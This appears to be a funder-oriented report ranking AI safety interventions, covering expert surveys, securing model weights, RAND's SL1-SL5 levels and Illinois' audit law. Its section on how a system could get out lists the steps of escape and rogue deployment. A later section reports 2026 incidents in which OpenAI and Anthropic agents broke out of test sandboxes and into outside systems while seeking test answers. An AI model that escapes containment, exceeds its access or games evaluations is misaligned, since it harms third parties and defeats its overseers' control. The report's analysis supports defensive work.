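O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 research areas. They did this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did so. For each area, they marked how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

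- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million more over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress on those problems.

Multiplying the two averages gives a score out of 25, which O'Brien and colleagues call "promise".

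The promise score uses the same sum and period as the standard increment, but it differs from tractability in the three-factor equation because the increase is a fixed number of dollars rather than a percentage. Respondents should therefore already have allowed for neglectedness when scoring promise, so multiplying promise by neglectedness would count neglectedness twice.

Research on forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, scoring 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Most of the top ten areas concerned evaluating or monitoring AI systems. Security areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. The table compares them with monitoring of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

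| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Rank by promise, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 4 |
| Confidential computing, which shields weights and code while a model runs | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 31 |
| Data centre security | 4.14 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 34 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 41 |
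| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 58 |

Access control ranked joint third for importance but 44th for promise. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such areas need coordinated programmes lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million. This is plausible, because much of the remaining work is engineering inside companies and data centres. But a donor could also fund something the question did not cover, such as a campaign for a rule requiring developers to spend their own money on security.

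The wording also penalises projects that are unlikely to succeed. In the worked example, $10 million raised the probability of a change by only 2 percentage points. An expert who believed that estimate would have to disagree that the money "would lead to significant, measurable advancements", because 98 times in 100 it would make no difference. The project would get a 1 or a 2 for tractability, the same score as a project with no chance of success.

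Some rankings also depend on only a few raters. If one of the four people who rated access control had given it one more point for tractability, it would have come 34th instead of 44th. Two more points from the same person would have taken it to 26th. Seven people rated data centre security, but they disagreed so much that a rough 95% interval for its average tractability score runs from 2.0 to 4.8, which is most of the scale. The 16 people who rated the detection of hidden abilities in models agreed much more closely.

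The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two areas on the list fall short on tractability, and two others that qualify are missing. Another 29 areas dropped out of the analysis because too few people rated them. One was auditing mechanisms, so the survey provides no evidence on the technical side of audits.

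### The 2026 agenda for AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers only security, but includes government policy as well as engineering. The main organisations behind it were Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND, an American research institute. Five interviews helped the team draw up 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work on it. In the end, 68 projects had complete scores.

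The appendix combines the three inputs like this:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The formula uses the inverse of effort to represent tractability and the number of existing efforts to represent neglectedness. Adding 1 to that number avoids the division by zero that Arepo complained about. Gekker and colleagues justify it as dividing the value equally between the existing projects and one new one. However, an equal share is an average, and a funder needs the marginal value. Suppose four groups are working on a problem, each with an independent 50% chance of solving it. A fifth group with the same chance raises the probability of a solution by only 3 percentage points, but the formula assigns it a fifth of the value. The result also isn't a value per dollar, because effort includes organisational complexity and the difficulty of coordination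 as well as money.

Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues replaced the importance ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. This is sensible because the best projects may be many times as valuable as good ones. It also makes a project's importance score depend mostly on how many people gave it a 5. If ten raters all give a project a 4, it scores 10, but if three of them switch to a 5, it scores 37. With 14 raters, one person moving from 4 to 5 adds 6.4 points, enough to lift the project ranked fifth on importance to first.

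| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied divisor: effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | roughly 2,000 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | about 39 |
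| Online hub of security guides and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 4 |

Gekker and colleagues report that only two areas, the audit protocols and the risk framework for AI agents, reached the top ten on both importance and cost-effectiveness. There are so few because cost-effectiveness depends largely on the divisor, which varies several hundredfold among the 20 areas with published scores, while importance varies about fivefold. The hub of guides is the least important of the 20 but the most cost-effective. The two areas on both lists are documents that a competent team could write without building new hardware or waiting for a government, and workshop participants still rated them important. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes the cost-effective projects as foundational and many of the most important ones as among the hardest to carry out.

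On the raw scores, the overlap is even smaller. The framework for AI agents ranks 11th on importance and reached the published top ten because Gekker and colleagues merged two higher-ranked projects on sharing information. The audit protocols have the second-highest cost-effectiveness score but are missing from the published table of the ten most cost-effective areas. A funder should work from the full scores in the appendix.

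Some of the people behind the agenda could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, including two who founded the company and own part of it. Their disclosure statement says that recommendations on audits, security standards and red-teaming (having experts attack a system to find its weaknesses) could expand the market for Irregular's services. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The recommendations on agents could help sell those tools.

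RAND therefore sent the paper to independent reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome. They read the full disclosure before judging whether the method could have favoured the companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a serious safeguard, but reviewers cannot tell how a differently chosen workshop would have voted. Both of the areas said to be on the two top-ten lists match a declared interest, audits for Irregular and agents for Watertight AI. That does not show bias, because people often start companies to work on what they already think matters, but it is a good reason to get a second estimate from people with no financial interest in these areas.

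Experts in both studies rated confidential computing among the most important areas, but its cost-effectiveness in the agenda is the lowest of the 20 published scores, and its tractability in the earlier survey is mediocre. The results for secure storage of model weights are similar. Because the studies used different questions and scoring methods, their agreement is better evidence than either ranking alone, though some experts may have taken part in both.

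### Surveys of governance measures

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance out. Surveys that do cover it have mostly asked which measures experts favour, and experts favour nearly all of them. In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported overwhelming support among 51 experts for many practices, including third-party audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. A 2024 survey on systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) found that at least 91% of experts considered every proposed measure technically feasible, though a feasible measure may still lack the votes to become law. Depending on the kind of risk, 62–87% agreed that outside audits before deployment would be effective, and 70–91% said the same of reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. These ranges overlap too much to be useful for choosing between the two.

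Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked more useful questions in *Governing rapid technological change*. They invited 203 experts on European AI policy to two survey rounds in mid-2024, and 29 replied at least once. The panel rated the desirability and likelihood of some policies separately, and tended to rate the desirable ones, such as giving citizens more say, as less likely. It also largely agreed that enforcement would matter more than the technical details of the law, which suggests that a campaign should keep spending after a law passes.

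But p is the amount that the money adds to a policy's probability, not the probability itself. A policy with a 5% chance may be hopeless, or it may just have had no campaign behind it. If the chance is already 90%, the money can add at most 10 percentage points. A "desirable" rating also doesn't mean that a policy reduces R, since several panellists were more concerned about nearer-term harm to society than about existential risk. The first round also asked people to rank options. Some found this hard because many options seemed equally good, so Ojanen and colleagues dropped the ranking questions from the second round.

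A funder working on misaligned AI might learn more from Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a single project. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities invited 229 people who knew the field and received 107 replies, a response rate of about 47%, compared with 10% for the 2025 survey of technical research. The results are in a separate folder with a policy on how readers may share them, so they have contributed little to public debate. The survey also predates most of today's AI laws.

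More recent studies address other questions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how ready governance capabilities were at the end of August 2026. It finds gaps, and lists independent verification and cross-border warnings among the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks. A gap means that work remains to be done, which is closer to evidence of neglectedness than of value. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues did not rate individual measures.

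*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) scores combinations of policies on how much harm they prevent, what experts think they cost and how much the public wants them. Its test case is the harm that generative AI does in the media, which is far from catastrophic. The analysts varied the weights on the three components to see which policies remained viable. Giving cost more weight left fewer policies, but some remained viable across the different weightings. A funder could test any ranking this way and distrust a top result that depends on one choice of weights.

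### Why multiplying ratings misleads

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distances between the steps. A 4 isn't twice as much as a 2, and any other numbers in the same order would be just as legitimate. But the products of ratings depend on which numbers we pick. Suppose one project gets 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and another gets 3 and 4. The products are 10 and 12, so the second project scores higher. If we express the same expert opinions using the security agenda's values for importance, under which a 5 becomes 100 and a 3 becomes 1, the products are 200 and 4, and the first project scores fifty times as high as the second.

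Even the starting point of the scale affects the scores. In the 2025 survey, the top area's promise is 1.6 times that of access control, but it would be double if the ratings ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. Because the scale starts at 1, an important area can also score 5 points when every rater strongly disagrees that money would help.

The scale is also too short. The highest possible promise score is 25 times the lowest, and in practice the top area scored less than five times as much as the bottom one. Real projects can differ far more. If one project has an added probability of 2% on a pathway with 20% of the risk, and another has 0.02% on a pathway with 2%, the first is a thousand times as valuable for the same effect size. An expert who knew this could still only give one a 5 and the other a 1.

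The statements cause a further problem, because agreement reflects both how large respondents think an effect would be and how confident they are in it. One respondent may answer 5 (strongly agree) because they think solving a problem would remove nearly all of the risk, and another because they are certain it would remove a modest but significant part.

### Experts rating their own fields

For the 2025 survey, O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area, and asked them to rate areas that matched their expertise. This kept out uninformed opinions, but it also meant researchers were largely rating the kind of work they do themselves. The survey's first page told them that their answers would help guide funders. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of real opportunities.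 It may be, but one would also expect this result from researchers who are rating their own field and know the ratings may influence its funding. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check how much this affected the ratings.

The scores for different areas are also hard to compare because different people rated them. If evaluation specialists rate more generously than security specialists, evaluation will score higher even if the two fields are equally promising. A better design would have everyone rate a few of the same areas, so that analysts could correct for generous and harsh raters.

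No survey covers all three kinds of intervention. The agenda includes some government policy, but only on AI security, and neither ranking includes a project to reduce the risk of war. The existing results can't be combined into one list because they use different units, such as a tractability score of 2.75 for access control and 87% agreement on audits. A survey could supply a common unit by asking each expert to estimate the pathway share, the effect size and the added probability that $10 million would buy. Analysts would then multiply each expert's answers together before averaging across experts. Many experts would dislike these questions, and some would refuse to answer. The rest would probably disagree by factors of a hundred or more, and seeing that disagreement would help a funder more than seeing an average score of 3.25.

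## Securing model weights and the computers that run AI

Both expert panels thought that securing AI systems was important but hard to advance with a small budget. To estimate what $10 million would achieve, suppose the goal is that, by the time their models could cause a catastrophe, the leading developers can stop even a powerful state from stealing the weights, and can keep a misaligned system from escaping their computers or taking them over. At the illustrative $250,000 per person a year, the money would pay 20 people to work on this for two years.

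### How theft could lead to a catastrophe

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the structure of the network), but RAND thinks this is harder to keep secret than the weights, which may reveal it.

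Safeguards built into the model would not stop the thief either. The security researcher Justin Cappos, quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" on a model that people run themselves, because users can bypass them. Most of the harm from a stolen model would come from deliberate misuse, which R excludes. Theft adds to R when the model is misaligned and the thief tests and monitors it less than its developer would have.

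Theft may also erase the developer's lead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. A developer with that lead can stop for three months to investigate a warning sign and still be ahead. Once a rival has the weights, every month of caution puts the developer a month behind. Protecting a lead improves safety only if the developer would use some of it to be cautious, and there is some evidence that developers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has paused internal training, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

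A single theft does limited damage, because Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models. If they continue, anyone will be able to run something like today's best American models in about half a year. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, so the developer could also pull ahead again with its next model, unless the thief had learned how to build one too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes such know-how as harder to isolate than weights. It is in code, documents and people's heads, and people can pass some of it on in a brief conversation.

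Even perfect weight security would preserve only part of a developer's lead, because rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Western developers have pledged to work together against distillation, but that foreign buyers can get logs of other people's conversations with a model, which is hard to prevent. China rejects the accusations.

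### How a system could get out

An escape needs no thief. It would take roughly these steps:

1. A developer trains a system with aims that nobody intended, and its tests miss them.
2. The developer lets the system write and run code on computers that connect to the weights or to the internet.
3. The system gets past its limits. It copies its weights to an outside server, or it stays on the developer's own machines and uses computing power that nobody gave it, which researchers call a rogue deployment.
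4. It finds enough money and computing power to keep running, and people cannot find or stop every copy.

A cap on outgoing data slows a model that is sending out its own weights, just as it slows a dishonest employee stealing them. It does nothing against a rogue deployment, which doesn't need to send the weights anywhere. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level of protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) classify a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of that threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. Protocols for getting useful work out of untrusted AI are a separate field of research, and the estimate here excludes them.

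### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them which attackers could carry out which attacks. The study identified 38 kinds of attack and recommended 167 measures (Nevo and Lahav, 2025, *The AI Security Landscape*). It sorts the measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

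| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
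| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for the attacking state. SL4 covers standard operations, which the most capable states can run more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 covers the handful they care about most. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of what is public, and up to $1 billion to spend over several years.

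Their draft would put a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside. The weights would sit in enclaves within that network. Each enclave would occupy a single building, run only approved code, and have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works because weights are far larger than a model's answers. At one megabyte a second, a connection can carry more than 100,000 words every second, but a terabyte of weights would take over 11 days to transfer. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

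The higher levels also require more independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, one attempt in four would succeed at SL3 and one in 256 at SL5. Real layers share staff, suppliers and software, so adding layers helps less than this calculation suggests. RAND claims only that SL5 could "plausibly" stop most of the attacks in question. A few of its experts thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while a few others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

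Developers do not publish their security levels, so the best guess comes from *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft standard. In May 2025 she thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some might have started on SL4 and others were much further behind. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was restructuring its research systems around isolation, and that frontier training should have no live internet access. Isolation is one element of SL5, but OpenAI adopted it to contain its own models, and it doesn't by itself stop a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier.

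### What the highest level would cost

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and doubts that anyone will build one without government support. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilots that run models but do not train them. A pilot could also house a model found after training to be dangerous. Donors could pay for some of this preparation, but $10 million would cover only 0.05% of a $20 billion project. The estimate is rough, and in early 2025 Nevo and Lahav said that nobody had yet done robust work on what SL3, SL4 or SL5 would cost.

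Some of the work has to start years in advance because chip makers need that long to build a new security feature into their products. Thiergart and colleagues therefore began with the requirements that take longest to meet. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to, which would still be too slow for a developer that saw the danger only three months ahead.

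For developers, the biggest drawback may be slower research. Under the draft standard, any transfer above the data limit must go on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. Thiergart said that government security clearances take too long for the industry, and that dividing up information as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She did not know whether a company at SL5 could still serve customers. OpenAI says that its new safety requirements, which are much milder than SL5, already slow its releases.

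Slower research reduces the lead that security is meant to protect. If SL5 slowed a developer by 10%, the developer would lose a little over a month of progress in a year, which may be worth accepting to keep a lead of six and a half months. If SL5 halved the developer's speed, that lead would disappear in 13 months without any theft. SL5 is easier to accept for a company whose models do most of its research, because less of the company's value comes from serving customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect such companies to be the main users of SL5.

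### Thefts and escapes so far

RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither model could have caused a catastrophe, so the leaks show only that weights can get out. Thiergart adds the case of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about the company's chip designs.

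None of these cases involved a state stealing a frontier model's weights. That is weak evidence of safety, because a good spy agency would leave the victim unaware. States have the means to attempt such a theft, since people from the intelligence community told Nevo and Lahav that China directly employs more than 100,000 hackers.

There is much better evidence of AI systems getting past their limits. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). During an internal security evaluation, several models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's production systems. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy,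 2026) reports that they were looking for answers to the test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

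More disclosures followed, which the blogger thezvi collected in *What Also Happened*. OpenAI notified dozens of third parties, starting with those whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services they may have disrupted. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were together reviewing tens of thousands of security incidents, some of which may turn out to be trivial. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards since July, but on 20 September another of its models escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it.

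These breaches showed that AI agents will break into other people's computers without being told to, which could reasonably have been doubted before. The agents did it for something as minor as a test result, and one of the richest developers failed to contain them. We know much less about the fourth step, survival. OpenAI could still pause the model that escaped in September, but that would not have been enough if copies of the weights had been running on computers it couldn't find. These accounts also don't describe systems that were trying to gain lasting power.

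### What outside money can change

Small sums have already changed how developers talk about security. In a review of the field for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Abbey Chaver writes that the industry adopted RAND's security levels as a voluntary standard. She adds that the levels appear in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that American government standards bodies base voluntary standards on the same levels, to protect models against tampering as well as theft. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. The task force grew from about 40 people in May 2025 to 100 on its technical side alone by March 2026.

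However, adopting a vocabulary requires little of a developer. Nevo reviewed the commitments in developers' 2025 policies. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI named no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Securing model weights is also difficult because an attacker needs only one open route to them. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. A developer that guards its main copy of the weights perfectly can still lose them from a forgotten second copy. Suppose an attacker has three independent routes to the weights, each with a 50% chance of success. The overall chance of theft is 87.5%. Closing one route lowers it to 75%, closing a second lowers it to 50%, and closing the last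 lowers it to zero. If each route takes the same amount of work to close, returns increase, and a project that closes one route achieves little until others close the rest. Partial progress still helps, because a developer that reaches SL3 has shut out most criminals even if a determined state can still get in.

Chaver describes progress in three stages. A policy institute defines a problem, engineers turn its proposals into something usable, and developers adopt the result through purchases, industry standards or regulation. She finds the engineering stage the least developed outside the companies themselves, so $10 million would probably do the most there. Progress also depends on hiring experienced security engineers from frontier developers, large cloud companies or national security agencies. If they cost $500,000 a year each instead of $250,000, the increment would pay for ten people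 instead of 20.

Outsiders can design security measures, such as a device that limits outgoing data, but they also cannot install them. A developer has to buy the device, rebuild its systems around it and accept slower work. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would reduce developers' productivity. Some insisted, for example, that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A donor should therefore ask a developer's security team what it would use before paying anyone to build it.

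### How neglected the work still is

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure with existential risk in mind, equivalent to 40–60 people working full time. That is about one in 20 of the field's 1,100 full-time equivalents. At $250,000 per full-time equivalent, this work costs $10–15 million a year. The standard increment would add $5 million a year, an increase of a third to a half.

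Chaver's count is rough. She calls her review relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent or non-public work, which would include much of what developers do for themselves. Her total also covers problems outside this area, such as verifying how others use their computing power, which has 20–30 of the contributors. She put 30–40 people on SL5 and rules for high security, and only one to five on detecting and responding to rogue deployments. She thought it highly unlikely that anyone outside the AI safety community would work on securing computers against rogue AI.

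That forecast now looks wrong. Since July 2026, OpenAI has restructured its internal research systems, and it now looks for gaps in them by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It has had to notify dozens of victims, which gives it commercial and legal reasons to pay for containment. Nobody has published what developers spend on containment, but it could easily exceed the whole $10–15 million.

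Commercial demand has grown less for defences against a determined state. Chaver likes the idea of start-ups selling security to developers, but notes a large gap between what customers want now and what SL5 requires. A company will find it easier to sell a tool that prevents embarrassing breaches like this year's than a chip feature that takes years to develop and matters only if a foreign intelligence service makes the buyer a top priority. Containment inside the leading companies is therefore no longer badly neglected, but work on SL5 components with long lead times probably still is. The same breaches may also have made outside work more tractable, since security teams that once had to argue for isolation can now cite the Hugging Face incident.

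### Superintelligence and developers' own budgets

One objection, which Chaver considers reasonable, is that a superintelligent system would evade any security, so people should concentrate on aligning AI. Thiergart agrees that no system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks strong containment would give people time to find better solutions. Her answer works for systems that are dangerous but not yet superintelligent, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were well short of superintelligence. The extra time helps only if people use it, for instance to study a misaligned system they have caught. The objection therefore lowers s, but not to zero. If a third of the escape risk comes from systems that good security could hold, and SL5 would stop half of those escapes, then SL5 would remove roughly 15% of the escape risk.

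Developers will certainly pay for some security themselves, because their models are worth billions, but Nevo gives two reasons why they will pay too little. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign power plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, developers are racing one another, so one that invests heavily in security falls behind if the others don't. Gekker and colleagues likewise call for public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further and argue that Washington should treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

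Companies' behaviour in 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI spent heavily on containment, but only after its models had attacked another company. Spending after the first disaster works for breaches that people can contain, but nobody can take back stolen weights. Even so, a donor who funds something that developers would have built a year later only makes it happen a year sooner. The money is best spent on shared designs and independent tests with long lead times, since no single company gains much from starting early. Stronger security could also concentrate power or provoke an attack, dangers covered in the discussion of interventions that could backfire.

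### Values for the comparison

The values below are illustrative. In the central estimate, theft accounts for only 10% of R because open models would soon match most stolen ones. Escape accounts for only 20% because many catastrophes could begin with a system that its developer had willingly deployed and connected to the internet, when containment would no longer apply. Together, the two pathways give an f of 30%.

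If SL5 would prevent 60% of thefts, but distillation and stolen know-how would cancel half of the benefit, it removes 30% of the theft risk. It removes 15% of the escape risk, as calculated above. Averaging the two reductions, weighted by the two shares, gives s = 20%.

Suppose the 20 people have a 30% chance of producing a usable component, and developers have a one in three chance of installing it in time. Because of the weakest-link problem, suppose also that there is only a 10% chance that everything else is in place and this component was the missing piece. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a p of 1%.

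| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (pathway share) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| s (effect size) | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| p (added probability) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $100 million | $15 million |
| Years to effect | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Reduction in risk, with R at 5% | 0.0025 basis points | 0.3 basis points | 3 basis points |

"Low" and "high" refer to the benefit, so the low column has the most existing spending and the longest delay. The high column's $15 million is the top of the range that Chaver's count implies, while the other two sums allow for unpublished spending by developers. The delays fit Nevo's proposal for a two-to-three-year sprint and the task force's target of 2028 or 2029, with some extra time in the low case. Because p already includes only changes that come in time, the delay should not reduce the estimate again.

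The three criteria provide a rough check. If past spending totals $200 million (two years at the central rate), an extra $10 million is a 5% increase. At the central values of s and p, it removes 0.2% of the pathways' risk, so tractability is 0.04, and doubling all past spending would remove about 3% of the risk. That is low but believable for work whose final stage costs tens of billions. A donor could improve the odds by funding the component only after a developer has firmly committed to installing it. If installation were certain, the central p would rise from 1% to 3%, and the expected reduction in risk from 0.3 to 0.9 basis points.

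## Laws that require independent audits of AI developers

A legislature can make AI developers adopt a security measure, which the outside groups that design such measures can't do. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American law to make AI developers hire independent auditors. A funder must now estimate how much such a law lowers the risk from misaligned AI, and what another $10 million could add now that one exists.

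### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold exempts firms with few or no lawyers, although the head of a start-up coalition objected that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for them, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

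From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on its "frontier AI framework", a public document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally.

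The Act lists the topics for the framework and lets each company choose its own danger thresholds and precautions. An auditor can therefore report that a developer broke its own rules, but does not have to judge whether the rules are adequate or the model is safe.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and security, and send the redacted copy to the state.

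Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger sum is about two days' revenue for the smallest company the Act covers. The Act does not let the state halt a model's training or release because of a bad audit.

### Other laws, and the attempt to override them

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the Illinois law with those of California and New York. The last column adds the European Union's AI Act, whose strictest rules for general-purpose models apply from a lower computing threshold.

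| | Illinois | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
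| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that New York requires a single audit, but Latham & Watkins find no audit requirement there.

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute overrode the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would have suspended them for three years.

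The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, was a more direct threat to SB 315. It would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. It would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. At a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

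### How an audit could lower the risk

An audit can prevent a catastrophe only if the auditor gets access to the relevant information, recognises the problem and reports it truthfully, and the developer or the state then fixes it.

SB 315 gives auditors fairly good access on paper. They may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, unredacted. But the company can require them to read the materials on its premises and take no notes, and the Act does not expressly let them run their own tests on a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, calls for deep and timely access and for continuous assurance instead of a yearly visit. An auditor who visits once a year could go a long time without examining a new model that the company is already using internally.

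Recognising the problem is the weakest step in an audit for misalignment. Even the developer's own researchers may miss a system that hides its aims, and an auditor who arrives later, with less computing power and less knowledge of the model, will rarely do better. The tech trade group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). TechNet has an interest in avoiding audits, but it is right that there is no agreed measure of whether a model is aligned.

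Auditors can more easily detect carelessness. They can check whether staff ran the promised tests, whether managers overruled a warning, and whether anyone confirmed that a test environment was closed. Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and a competent auditor might well have found the problem first. So audits help most where a developer could have noticed the misalignment but didn't look, or noticed it and carried on.

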